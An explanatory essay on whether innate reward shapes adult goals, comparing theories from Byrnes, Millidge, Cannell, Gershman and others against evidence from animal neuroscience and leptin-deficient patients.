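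Value can also spread from one concept to others the brain stores near it. Suppose a man strongly favours lower taxes, and everyone he listens to mentions lower taxes together with a new motorway. His brain comes to store the two ideas close together, and he starts to like the motorway. Millidge thinks this is how people come to hold sets of political views that have no logical connection, and that most propaganda works this way.

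Byrnes replied that impressing one's friends belongs in the same category as eating when hungry. People who are warm and fed still get innate rewards from status, so innate reward may leave fewer choices open than Millidge thinks. Byrnes also saw no reason to single out words, since many words have two meanings and people easily value one and not the other. Some people can hardly put their values into words.

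Millidge conceded that gaining status is rewarding in itself, and clarified that by "linguistic" he meant abstract concepts in general. But he added that people gain status by living up to whatever those around them value, so the same drive leads to very different behaviour in different places. Byrnes agreed that status doesn't explain everything directly, and gave his own wish to act with integrity as an example. He thinks this wish came from social drives and the situations he happened to be in, and that it now motivates him to some extent even when he is sure nobody will catch him.

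The two men now disagree less than their starting positions suggest. Both could say that an innate drive makes people want status among their peers and that culture determines what earns it, which again separates broad goals from specific ones. They should still disagree about a man who constantly hears an idea praised by people he doesn't admire. If an idea becomes attractive through the approval of people he admires, this praise should have no effect or even put him off. If Millidge is right about how value spreads, repetition should make the idea more attractive anyway, as long as he keeps hearing it alongside things he already likes.

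### Innate priors and the wish for control

Jacob Cannell, who has debated these questions with Byrnes, thinks genes can influence goals in at least two ways. They can build a preference into the reward function or give the value function a useful starting estimate. He would attribute a newborn rodent's flight from a bird-shaped shadow to the second. Byrnes attributes such reactions to hardwired brainstem circuits. He compares these circuits to a robot's battery monitor, which takes over and drives the robot to its charger when power runs low, but isn't prior knowledge inside the robot's learning algorithm.

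It matters where a preference sits because a starting estimate can wear off. Suppose genes give a child a starting value of 10 for something that never brings any reward. If she corrects half the error each time she tries it, the value falls to 5, 2.5, 1.25 and then about 0.6. An innate reward of 10 would have kept it at 10 for life. But a negative starting estimate can last if it stops her from trying the thing at all. If genes give stepping off a high ledge a value of −10, she never steps off and never corrects the estimate. Innate priors in the value function are therefore better at explaining lasting fears than lasting enthusiasms. They could give Christiano a fear that was not learned from reward, though it would be a fear of heights rather than of death as such.

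Cannell expects innate estimates to matter less in larger brains that learn for longer. He estimates that a human's learning takes about 10²⁵ operations in total and a cat's about 10²¹. A human therefore has roughly ten thousand times as much computation for improving on what the genes supplied.

Cannell also thinks the reward function is mostly general. By default it rewards learning about the world and keeping one's options open, which he calls empowerment. A baby gets this kind of reward for gaining control of her limbs. Her parents' beliefs also affect what happens to her, so the same reward leads her to try to influence those beliefs. He thinks the wish for status grows out of this, without any separate drive for it. He sees the same thing in his dog and cat. When the dog pins the cat down, the cat can do almost nothing, so it learns to dislike that position and to run towards places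 it can escape from.

Byrnes objected that a newborn can't tell which skills will give it options later. Newborn bats flap their arms and newborn humans don't, although flapping is useless to both at that age. What gives an adult options also depends on circumstances. Lock picks may be handy in a city, but on a remote mountain they are only extra weight. Cannell answered that a bat's long arms lend themselves to flapping and a baby's short ones to flailing, and that estimates of one's options always depend on what one knows so far. This explains the difference between bats and humans fairly well, but not how an infant could prefer skills that become useful only years later, so some more specific preference may be necessary.

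Status is a better test between them. If people want admiration only because it gives them influence, a compliment from a stranger they will never meet again should matter little to them. If approval is an innate reward, the compliment should still please them. Most people probably do enjoy such compliments, but Cannell could reply that they learned to as children, when nearly everyone who admired them could also help them.

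### Goals that create their own reward

All of these accounts start from the assumption that something in the brain marks certain outcomes as good. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield ask how the brain could do this. A video game gives its player points, but nature provides no equivalent. The taste of an apple and the warmth of a hug are sensations like any others, and the brain has to work out that they are good.

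One account holds that the brain stores desired states, or setpoints, and that the reward for an action is how much it reduces D, the distance between a person's present state and her setpoints. Suppose a hiker is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. One way to combine the two is to treat them as the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, so D = √(3² + 4²) = 5. Drinking 2 units would reduce D to √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6, for a reward of 1.4. Eating 2 units would bring only 0.9, so she drinks. After that, drinking 2 more units would bring 0.6 and eating 2 units would bring 1.4, so she eats.

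Byrnes could accept all this, because the setpoints for food and water are innate and the formula is one possible reward function. The rival claim is that people also acquire setpoints for things like financial stability, moral worth and professional standing. In Juechems and Summerfield's example, a student choosing a career would have to compare an impossible number of futures to find the most rewarding one. They suggest that she instead starts by deciding to become a lawyer. An evening of revision then becomes rewarding because it brings her closer to law school.

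As evidence, Juechems and Summerfield cite a study of New York taxi drivers, who tended to go home once they had earned a fixed amount, even on busy days. Someone who only wanted more money would work longer on those days. The drivers may have had a setpoint for earnings, but they may also have stopped because busy days are more tiring.

In an experiment by Juechems and others, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. Activity in one part of the frontal cortex followed how much each choice evened out the numbers, regardless of the overall payoff. But the experimenters paid participants according to whichever animal they had fewer of, so participants had a financial reason to keep the numbers even. The result suggests that brains can track the distance to a goal, but not that people had acquired a goal of their own.

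The theory also has trouble explaining some simple behaviour. Animals go on eating after experimenters have put food directly into their stomachs, and hungry animals drink saccharin water, which doesn't feed them. Juechems and Summerfield concede that people and animals do some things just because they like them. They also acknowledge a larger gap in explaining how the student came to have the goal of being a lawyer. If she picked it because it promised reward, and reward is only progress towards goals, the explanation is circular. They suggest that some goals begin as means to older ones, that others come from friends and advertisers, and that the choice is partly arbitrary, but they say they don't know how people compute their goals.

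Gershman proposes a rule for making this choice. An agent that simply picked the most valuable goal it could reach would pick the same easy one again and again. In his model, people instead pick goals that they expect to turn out better than their current estimates. The formula is

U = V − V̂

where V is the value that pursuing a goal would really have, V̂ (V-hat) is the person's current estimate of that value, and U is the expected prediction error, the sum of all the prediction errors to come, with later ones counting for less.

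Suppose a woman can pursue one of several goals, each of which brings a reward of 1 when she reaches it and nothing before or after. Cooking a dish she has made many times takes one step, so with a discount factor of 0.9 its value is 0.9, and she knows this. Learning a song on the guitar takes two steps, the chords and then the whole song, so its value is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. But she doubts she can do it and puts the value at 0.2. She also overestimates her chances of a concert career.

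| Goal | V | V̂ | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar dish | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| New song | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| The same song, once she has mastered it | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Concert career | 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.25 |

She picks the song and loses interest once she can play it. To see where the 0.61 comes from, suppose she values having learned the chords at 0.4 and reaching the end of the song at 0.5. Her prediction errors are then 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.16 for the chords, 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.05 for the move to the end of the song, and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the reward itself. Discounting the second error by 0.9 and the third by 0.81 gives 0.16 + 0.045 + 0.405 = 0.61. The estimates for the later stages cancel out, so replacing 0.4 and 0.5 with other numbers would give the same total. Gershman has to assume that the estimates stay fixed, or nearly fixed, while the agent adds up the errors.

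People also return to familiar pleasures, and to account for this Gershman mixes V and U. If each counts for half, the new song scores 0.71, the dish 0.45 and the song she has mastered about 0.41, so she learns the new song first and then goes back to cooking.

The rule would explain why people pursue goals that seem pointless to everyone else. Gershman mentions a man who holds the world record for visiting the most pubs, at 46,495. It could also explain why people get used to good fortune. But the rule works only if the woman knows that her estimate is too low, and if she knew that, she could raise it. She might solve this problem by remembering which kinds of goals have surprised her before.

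The estimates also give the theory a lot of freedom. People at risk of Huntington's disease often avoid genetic tests, which Gershman explains by saying that they are too optimistic and expect a bad surprise. Pigeons prefer an option with an informative signal even though it gives them half as much food, and here his explanation is that they are too pessimistic and expect a good surprise. He has separate reasons for each assumption, such as evidence that people tend to be optimistic, but he acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether the theory can quantitatively predict which goals people choose.

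If people can choose what rewards them, a theory of goals has to explain why they don't choose to find everything rewarding. In Gershman's model, doing so would leave no good surprises. Ainslie (2013), a psychiatrist who studies addiction, thinks appetite sets the limit. He started from gambling, video games and other activities that can become addictive although they deliver no drug or food. Behavioural scientists usually trace the appeal of such activities back, through a chain of predictions, to some innately rewarding event. Ainslie thinks this explanation is often implausible. If winning at cards attracted people only because it had once been paired with something better, it should lose its appeal when the pairing ends.

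Ainslie's main example is solitaire. Nobody is watching, and winning leads to nothing else. The player begins by taking a small interest in how the cards fall. Each good or bad turn then gives him an occasion to feel something, and his interest grows. Ainslie compares this to betting a little of one's own motivation. The player can't make the bet as large as he likes. He couldn't find the next card extremely important even if a billionaire offered him a million dollars to do so. He could cheat and win every game, but he soon learns that this ruins the game. Several games in a row tire him, and a rest restores his interest. But once he is good enough to predict what will happen, rest no longer helps and he needs a harder game.

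Ainslie admits his account is far less exact than the standard models. It explains well why people like uncertain, difficult games, but so does Gershman's formula. Someone who believes in innate reward can also answer that play satisfies an innate drive. Byrnes thinks fun is innate, and if he is right, solitaire can be rewarding without predicting any larger success.

### When a drive explains too much

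We can find a reward function to fit any behaviour, as the reply about fun illustrates. If a retired man spends his days building model railways, we can say that he has a drive for fun, or for mastery, or for model railways. A function that gives 1 to everything he did and 0 to everything he didn't do will always fit. So if we infer a person's reward function from his behaviour, we learn nothing by using it to explain the same behaviour. The reader who answered Christiano by adding children's success and staying alive to the list of rewards ran into this problem.

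Most of the rivals face the same problem. To explain the man's hobby, we can say that he has a setpoint for a finished railway or that the hobby gives him control, or we can set his V̂ at whatever level makes railways surprising. Gershman notes that we can redescribe even an agent that chooses its own rewards as an ordinary learner with one fixed reward function, if we count its current goal as part of its situation. A defender of innate reward could therefore say that seeking good surprises is itself an innate drive. That might be true, but it would give us almost no help in predicting whether a person will take up railways or the guitar.

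To avoid circularity, we need evidence of the drive that doesn't come from the goal we want to explain. The most direct evidence is physical. If researchers find a group of brain cells that responds to company in animals that have never had any, and switching those cells off makes the animals stop seeking company, then the drive is more than a label. An infant's response to something on first meeting it is also evidence, because the infant can't have learned its value from earlier rewards, although the response could still come from an innate prior or a reflex.

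Researchers could also measure a drive in one setting and use it to predict behaviour in another. For example, they could record how strongly five-year-olds respond to praise from a stranger, then predict which of them will save money, follow rules or volunteer at twenty-five. Even if the predictions were right, the researchers would have to rule out the possibility that parents who praise their children a lot produced both the early response and the later behaviour. The list of drives also has to be much shorter than the list of goals it explains.

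The rival accounts need similar checks. We could ask people how well they expect to do at several new hobbies before they choose one, which would give a measure of V̂ that doesn't depend on the choice. To support Millidge's account, we would have to show that people had absorbed an idea before they began to find it rewarding.

The accounts differ most clearly over goals that someone has only just adopted. Suppose an experimenter asks a volunteer to collect blue tokens that are worth nothing. If Juechems and Summerfield are right, a blue token should act as a reward as soon as the volunteer accepts the goal. Ainslie would expect the volunteer's interest to build up over several rounds, and Byrnes would expect it to depend partly on whether she wants to please the experimenter. Most of the predictions below follow from the proposed mechanisms, but their proponents haven't stated them. The modest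 claim is missing because it doesn't specify which goals should change.

| Account | If innate reward changes | If culture changes | When someone adopts a new goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total claim (all desires come from innate reward) | All goals eventually change, as learned values adjust | Goals change only if different acts now lead to innate reward | It motivates only through a link to past or present innate reward |
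| Byrnes | Broad goals change; without a drive for approval, long-term and moral goals weaken | Specific goals change, following the people one admires | Progress feels good if one can imagine others admiring it |
| Millidge | Bodily wants change, but ideals mostly stay | Ideals change, even if innate reward stays the same | It guides plans once it seems the right thing to do; reward may come later |
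| Cannell | Most goals change if the balance between curiosity and control changes | People seek control in new ways | It attracts people if it promises knowledge or more options |
| Juechems and Summerfield | Bodily wants change, but learned setpoints stay | People acquire different setpoints | Progress is rewarding at once |
| Gershman | Choice of goals changes if prediction errors change; a change in hunger alone matters less | People meet different goals and expect different things of them | Progress is rewarding while it beats expectations, then interest fades |
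| Ainslie | Pastimes change little unless the appetite for interest itself changes | People find interest in different activities | Interest builds gradually, then fades if the outcome becomes predictable |

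## Animal studies: brain cell types and altered drives

Researchers can get physical evidence of a drive, separate from the goal it is meant to explain, more easily from animals than from people. They can count the cell types in a mouse's brain, raise a monkey that never sees a face, or switch on the cells that make a mouse hungry.

### Cell types across the brain

In 2023, several teams published atlases of the whole mouse brain, for which they sorted cells by the genes active in them and mapped where each type lies. They found thousands of types, with the greatest variety deep in the brain, in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum. Neuroscientists had long expected to find the greatest variety in the cortex, because it handles the most complex thinking, and one had estimated that it might contain as many as 1,000 types. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but they,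 like the striatum and hippocampus, repeat largely the same types from one area to the next.

Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, propose that the number of cell types T in a region with N neurons follows a power law,

T = c × Nᵏ

where c is a constant. They think k is below 1 in the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum, and above 1 in the hypothalamus, brainstem and pallidum. Suppose, for illustration, that k is 0.2 in the first group and 1.2 in the second. A region with ten times as many neurons would then have about 1.6 times as many cell types if it belonged to the first group, and about 16 times as many if it belonged to the second.

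Chen and Macosko's explanation is that a learning system can grow by adding copies of the same circuit, much as engineers enlarge an artificial network without rewriting its code. This may be how the human cortex doubled in size relative to the chimpanzee's in only six million years. Each inborn drive or reflex, however, has its own inputs and job, so it needs its own cells. They adopt Byrnes's division of the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem, and describe the Steering Subsystem as the animal's reward function.

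The preprint is not independent support for Byrnes, because its authors thank him for the idea of the two subsystems and for help with the writing. It also has not been peer reviewed. The cell counts are better supported than the interpretation, since several teams found the same pattern.

The counts fit Byrnes's model, but many inborn jobs have nothing to do with reward. One of Chen and Macosko's examples is swallowing. A brainstem circuit has to trigger dozens of muscles in the right order and coordinate them with breathing so that food doesn't enter the airway. That requires specialised cells, but it doesn't teach the animal to want anything. The retina also has dozens of cell types, many of which perform a particular visual computation, and their variety isn't evidence that the eye sets our goals. A variety of cell types is a sign of inborn machinery in general. Researchers have to work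 out what the cells do to find out how much of that machinery computes reward.

The number of cell types in a circuit also doesn't measure its influence on behaviour. A reward circuit with three types could shape more of an animal's lifelong behaviour than a swallowing circuit with thirty. Byrnes supposes that the cortex starts out empty, but the small number of cell types there doesn't show this. Two cells of the same type can have different connections, and genes might guide those connections without creating a new type. A better test for inborn content in the cortex is to raise animals without the experience that could have produced it.

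### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Faces are a good test because adult monkeys have several patches of cortex that respond more to faces than to other objects, and these patches are in much the same places in every monkey. People have similar areas. This consistency might suggest that genes put them there.

*Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (Arcaro, Schade and colleagues, 2017) describes three macaques raised without seeing faces. The staff who fed and played with them wore welders' masks. The monkeys had toys and fur-covered substitute mothers, and could hear and smell other monkeys behind a curtain. The researchers scanned the brains of these three and of four normally raised macaques while the monkeys looked at pictures.

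By the age of 200 days, the normal monkeys had strong and stable face patches, while the face-deprived monkeys had weak and inconsistent ones, or none. The rest of the deprived monkeys' visual cortex seemed normal, with areas for bodies and scenes in the usual places. Their hand areas were, if anything, larger, averaging 311 cubic millimetres against 202 in the normal monkeys. Across 19 pictures that contained both faces and hands, all four normal monkeys looked more at the faces, and all three deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. According to a later review, *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, the deprived monkeys' face areas never reached normal strength, even after the monkeys had begun to see faces.

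So a monkey needs to see faces for its cortex to develop, or at least to keep, areas for them. This supports Byrnes's view that experience supplies the content of the cortex, although three monkeys are a small sample. But earlier work by the same group found that the visual system of newborn macaques already contains an orderly map of the visual field. Face patches develop mainly in the part of this map that handles the centre of gaze, where a monkey sees whatever it looks at directly. It seems that genes lay out the map and the monkey's looking habits determine what each part comes to respond to.

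Monkeys learn about faces, yet their face patches form in predictable places. This counts against Turner's argument that genes can't attach a desire to a learned concept because they can't predict where in the brain the concept will form. In principle, genes could wire a reward circuit to one of those places and rely on normal experience to teach it about faces. But faces are visible, and nobody has shown that the concept of death or of cheating forms in a similarly predictable place.

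The findings on where the monkeys looked are harder to interpret. Byrnes thinks a brainstem mechanism turns newborns' attention to faces. Arcaro's team concluded that monkeys learn to look at faces because faces matter in their daily lives. The deprived monkeys would have learned to look at hands for the same reason. If Arcaro's team is right, the seemingly innate prior would be partly a product of reward.

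Other researchers disagree. The review *Face processing in animal models* cites studies of macaques that were raised without seeing faces and still preferred them, including some that were only three weeks old. Arcaro and colleagues answer that in the best known of these studies, on Japanese macaques, the deprived animals looked at faces more than at objects on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their own monkeys were at least 90 days old when they first saw pictures of faces, so an inborn preference could have faded by then. They think a preference that needs experience to survive is hard to distinguish from a learned one. Such a preference would still fit Byrnes's account, because an infant only needs it for long enough to start learning about faces.

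After the experiment, the deprived monkeys moved in with other young macaques and, according to the researchers, fitted in normally. This suggests that a monkey may not need face patches to want company. The evidence is weak, though, because these monkeys had smelled and heard other monkeys all their lives, and people had played with them several times a day.

### Switching rewards and drives on

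In 1954, the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner placed electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats turn on the current by pressing a lever. When the electrode was in certain places, the rats pressed over and over, although they got only the current and no food. But an electrode excites every kind of cell near its tip, so Olds and Milner could not tell which cells produced the reward. Neuroscientists now regard the result as early evidence about dopamine neurons.

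Recordings from monkeys later made the link to dopamine more precise. In experiments recounted in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons fired more when an unexpected reward arrived, fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive, and did not react to a fully expected reward. This is how δ, the reward prediction error, behaves in the example of the child visiting her friend. With training, the response also moved from the reward to the cue that predicted it (Aquili, 2014, *The causal role between phasic midbrain dopamine signals and learning*). However, recordings alone can't show whether these bursts of firing cause learning or just accompany it.

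To find out, researchers had to produce the bursts themselves. *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, a review, describes how they make dopamine neurons in rodents produce a light-sensitive protein, so that a brief flash through an optical fibre can switch the cells on or off at a chosen moment. In 2013, Steinberg and colleagues used this method in rats that had learned that a sound meant sugar water. They then added a visual cue to the sound and gave the same sugar water. Rats normally learn little about the added cue, because they already expect sugar water after the sound. But when the researchers activated dopamine neurons as the sugar water arrived, the rats did learn to respond to the visual cue. The same stimulation at other times had little effect.

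The formula for δ shows why the timing matters. Suppose the sugar brings a reward of 10 and the sound already has a value of 10. Then δ is 10 − 10 = 0, and the visual cue keeps its value of 0. If the artificial burst acts like an extra error of 4, and the rat corrects its estimate by half the error, the value of the visual cue rises to 2.

In a related experiment, monkeys chose between a picture followed by juice plus dopamine stimulation and a picture followed by juice alone. Over 20 to 25 repetitions, they came to choose the first. The juice was the same, so their preference came from inside their brains. This is one half of the two-way test of "outsized". Changing the reward changed the goal, but the goal was small and specific, and nobody measured how much a comparable change to something other than reward would have changed it.

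The hypothalamus contains a group of neurons that become active when a mouse lacks food. In 2015, Betley and colleagues showed that mice avoid having these neurons switched on and come to prefer flavours and places paired with silencing them. Signs of food quickly reduced the neurons' activity. Mice therefore seem to learn from hunger partly because it is unpleasant, which makes whatever relieves it attractive. Chen and Macosko note that other cell groups can produce thirst, breathlessness, itch or nausea in rodents.

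Social drives are more relevant to the goals of adult humans. According to an article in the magazine Asterisk, Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the mouse to seek company. This physical evidence could justify treating a drive for company as a brain mechanism rather than just a label for behavior. It doesn't establish a drive for approval, though, because a mouse can want others nearby without caring what they think of it.

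Male mice that have never mated usually attack pups. In 2014, Wu and colleagues, also in Dulac's laboratory, activated a group of neurons in the preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus. The males stopped attacking pups and began to groom them. Destroying these neurons impaired parental care in both sexes. Mice therefore have neurons dedicated to caring for young, so specialized cells control more than appetite.

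This doesn't show that the cells work through reward. The males changed their behaviour while the neurons were active, without a long period in which grooming could have become rewarding. The cells may have triggered inborn grooming movements, changed how the pups smelled to the males, or made contact with the pups pleasant. Only the last involves the reward function. The result is therefore better evidence for the influence of the Steering Subsystem than for that of reward. It also differs greatly from Christiano's example of parents who want their children to succeed, since a mouse can groom a pup without any idea of the pup's future.

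In songbirds, reward can depend on something the animal has learned. A young bird memorises the song of an older one and then practises it thousands of times. According to Asterisk, its dopamine neurons respond to how much closer a note comes to the memorised song. When the bird sings to a mate, the error signals are weaker, and it performs the song instead of correcting it. The broad goal of matching a tutor is presumably innate, but the specific tune depends on which bird was singing nearby. This seems to support both Byrnes's emphasis on innate drives and Juechems and Summerfield's view that progress towards an acquired target can be rewarding.

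### Salt that rats had only known as disgusting

In all the learning experiments above, the animal could have remembered how good or bad something was and acted on that memory later. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, tested whether an animal can want something it has only ever found unpleasant.

In one experiment, researchers trained 12 rats in a chamber where metal levers slid out of the walls. One lever appeared with a sound just before a tube squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. The rats gaped in disgust. Another lever came before a squirt of sugar water, and nothing followed the third. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

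After at least 50 pairings, the researchers gave the rats injections that made their bodies act as if they were short of sodium. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so the rats had never been in this state before. The next day, the levers came out again, but without any salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it and within a few seconds were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored the third lever, so they had not simply become more active.

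The rats tasted the salty water again only after this, and now they mostly licked their lips. Several days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the salt lever lost much of its appeal, although they had not tasted the salty water in the meantime.

A learner that stores only past rewards can't do this. Suppose each squirt of salt brings a reward of −4, and after many pairings the lever also has a value of −4. The injections change the rat's body but not this stored number, so the rat should avoid the lever as before. No salt follows the lever during the test, so the reward is 0 each time. If the rat corrects half the error after each appearance, the value goes from −4 to −2 to −1 and never rises above zero. The rat would have to taste the salt in its new state before the lever could become attractive.

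Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, offer a formula that can explain the change. It is a more general version of the setpoint formula in the previous section, and they call the distance D the drive:

D(H) = ᵐ√( |h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + … )

H stands for the whole state of the body, h₁ is the present level of one quantity, such as sodium, and h₁* is its setpoint. The numbers n and m determine how steeply the drive grows as the body moves away from its setpoints. The reward for something that changes the body's state by K is again the fall in D:

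r = D(H) − D(H + K)

If sodium is the only variable, with n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the squared distance from the setpoint. A healthy rat is already at its setpoint, so a squirt of salt that adds 2 units raises its drive from 0 to 2² = 4, and the reward is 0 − 4 = −4. The same squirt lowers the drive of a rat that is 6 units short from 6² = 36 to 4² = 16, so the reward is 36 − 16 = 20. The lever signals the same amount of salt in both cases, but the salt is bad for the healthy rat and very good for the depleted rat.

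For this to work before the rat has tasted anything, the rat needs two things besides the formula. Its world model must link the lever to a salty taste, not just to something nasty, and its brain must treat a salty taste as a sign of sodium. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals estimate what food will do to the body from its taste or smell, and that this estimate can come from learning or from evolution. These rats had never been short of sodium, so they could not have learned that salt relieves a shortage, and the link between salty taste and sodium is probably innate.

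Robinson and Berridge prefer a different formula, from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, in which the brain adjusts a stored value to suit its present state by adding the natural logarithm of a factor κ (kappa) to the learned reward. When κ is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the value stays the same. A learned value of −4 becomes positive only if κ exceeds about 55, whose logarithm is roughly 4. This can reproduce the rats' behaviour, but the formula alone doesn't explain why κ rises for salt and not for sugar. Keramati and Gutkin's formula does explain the difference, because salt affects its sodium term and sugar doesn't.

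Keramati and Gutkin also object that animals can act on needs that have not yet arisen. In an older experiment, animals received an alcohol injection every day after a distinctive signal. Alcohol lowers body temperature, but over eight days the drop largely disappeared. On the ninth day, the signal came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves in advance. Their temperature was normal when the signal came, so no present need could have amplified a stored value. A learner that predicts how its body's state will change can handle such cases.

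The salt result does not extend to all learned behaviour. In some earlier experiments, rats that had learned to perform an action for salt did not work harder for it when they first became short of sodium, until they had tasted it in that state. Robinson and Berridge think the results differ because their lever was a distinctive cue, which can itself become attractive, while a decision about an action relies more on memories of how good its outcome was. Stored values therefore guide some behaviour, as the shard theorists suppose, but Robinson and Berridge's experiment shows that they don't guide all of it.

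Byrnes's model passes this test more easily than a theory in which goals are only stored past reward. In his model, one learned predictor estimates how likely a salty taste is, and hardwired circuits set the value of that taste according to the body's state. That value can reverse without any change in the predictor. If social drives work in the same way, a woman who has just moved to a strange city might suddenly want to ring a cousin whose calls have always bored her, without first having to enjoy one.

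The injections changed the rats' need for salt, which is an input to the reward function, but not the function itself. So the experiment doesn't show what would happen if an animal had a different reward function. It does show that an innate rule can immediately override a learned dislike in a situation the animal has never met. Innate reward can therefore influence an adult directly, as well as through values learned from past rewards. But the need for sodium is unusually simple, and a taste identifies what satisfies it. People can't identify by taste or smell which career will bring respect, so for such goals the brain has to rely much more on what it has learned.

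### What dopamine signals

Dopamine neurons' response to salt also depends on the body's need for it. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that salty water normally reduced these neurons' activity in rats below its resting level, as a punishment would. After the rats had lost sodium, the same taste produced larger peaks than sugar did. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* reproduced this pattern by adding a drive function like Keramati and Gutkin's to an ordinary reinforcement learning model.

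Neuroscientists disagree about whether dopamine signals the prediction error, δ, in the textbook formula. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes three experiments in which researchers activated dopamine neurons while rats learned that one event followed another. If the bursts were simple prediction errors, the earlier cue should have become valuable in itself, but the paper reports that it did not. Instead, the rats learned to expect the later event when the cue appeared, whether or not that event was a reward. On this view, dopamine helps to build the world model as well as to assign value.

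In 2022, Jeong and colleagues gave mice sugar water at random times, with no cue to predict it. A prediction error should not grow under these conditions, but the dopamine response to the sugar grew with experience. They proposed that dopamine marks an event as important enough for the brain to look back and work out what caused it.

*Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value* provides evidence on the other side. Researchers altered dopamine activity in mice either when a visual cue appeared or when the outcome arrived. Only the change at the outcome affected learning, as we would expect if the signal there is a prediction error. Different dopamine neurons may also do different things. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, cite evidence that individual neurons carry errors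 about particular features of a situation rather than one overall score. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to its own part of the fly's learning centre. That would fit Byrnes's model, which has hundreds of predictors that learn from separate signals.

Most of this dispute is over how the brain learns from reward, and the claim that innate reward has an outsized influence is compatible with several answers. If Jeong's team is right, for example, the brain learns about causes by looking back from important events, but something still has to make sugar important to a mouse. The dispute does weaken some of the evidence from stimulation. The rats in Steinberg's experiment may have responded to the visual cue because the burst made the cue itself valuable, or because it strengthened their expectation that sugar would follow.

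In 2025, Greenstreet and colleagues trained mice to choose between two actions according to a sound, and recorded dopamine at the rear of the striatum. The signal reflected how unexpected the mouse's action was, regardless of reward, and strengthened whatever the mouse repeatedly did in response to a given sound. Mice still needed the ordinary reward prediction error to learn which choice was rewarded, but the action signal helped make that choice stable once they had learned it.

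A man may keep driving the same route to work after a shorter road has opened, perhaps for a similar reason. This is a habit and not a goal, since he isn't seeking any outcome that the old route serves better. But if repetition also strengthened plans and ambitions, someone might keep pursuing a career partly because she had pursued it for years, and reward would explain less of what adults want. We can't determine whether repetition has this effect from an experiment in which mice respond to sounds.

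## People whose drives were changed by illness, drugs or genes

Rare mutations and common medicines have changed some people's drives while their family, language and culture stayed the same. These cases are the closest we have to an experiment that alters a person's reward function and measures how much their goals change. But most of the studies are small, few are randomised, and researchers have measured eating and gambling far more often than ambitions.

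### Children without leptin

Fat cells release the hormone leptin, so people with more fat have more leptin in their blood. Leptin quiets cells in the hypothalamus that produce hunger, the counterparts of the hunger neurons in the mouse experiments. A few people inherit two faulty copies of the leptin gene and make no leptin, so their brains react as if they were starving. According to the review *Hypothalamic obesity*, people with such defects feel an intense drive to eat, find food highly rewarding and have trouble feeling full.

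In 2002, Farooqi, Matarese and colleagues treated three such children with daily leptin injections for up to four years (*Beneficial effects of leptin on obesity, T cell hyporesponsiveness, and neuroendocrine/metabolic dysfunction*). To measure hunger, the team offered each child a 4,400-calorie meal after an overnight fast and secretly weighed what was left. The meal had to be this large because one girl had previously finished a 1,670-calorie one. After two months of leptin, the children ate 45 to 84% less.

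The children's hunger also came back at times. In two of them, antibodies temporarily blocked the injected hormone, and both overate and gained weight again. The treatment worked again in one of them once the antibodies had disappeared, and a higher dose controlled relapses in all three children. Each child had the same parents and home throughout, so upbringing can't explain the changes in hunger.

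Leptin, like a meal, is an input to the reward function, not part of the function. Other inputs worked even before treatment, since the children lost their appetite during infections, as other children do. But for someone who has never had the hormone, its effect is about as large and lasting as a change in the reward function would be.

Leptin also changed how much patients liked food. In a later study by Farooqi's group, which had only two patients, the patients rated pictures of various foods. Their average rating after a meal fell from 8.9 out of 10 before treatment to 5.9 during the first week of leptin, Scientific American reported. Before treatment, activity in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, correlated with how much they liked the food, whether or not they had eaten. After treatment, it did so only when they were hungry, according to *The Use of Functional MRI to Study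 Appetite Control in the CNS*.

The result resembles that of the rats that suddenly wanted salt, but those rats wanted it before they had tasted any in their new state. A week includes about twenty meals, enough for ordinary learning to lower the value of food. So we can't tell whether leptin directly changed how much the patients liked food or they learned that eating had become less rewarding.

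Adults also respond to leptin, even after decades of learning to value food. In *Phenotypic effects of leptin replacement on morbid obesity, diabetes mellitus, hypogonadism* (2004), three leptin-deficient adults took the hormone for 18 months. Their average body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height, fell from 51.2 to 26.9, and they became more active. The researchers told the student newspaper Daily Bruin (2002) that the patients had become noticeably more assertive and independent.

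That informal remark is the closest this research comes to showing a change in wider goals. The patients had lost an enormous amount of weight, and other people probably treated them differently. They had also begun sexual development, which the lack of leptin had held back. *The Effects of Leptin Replacement on Neural Plasticity* lists increases in grey matter after treatment, including in the hippocampus and areas that control movement. Any of these changes could have made someone more assertive.

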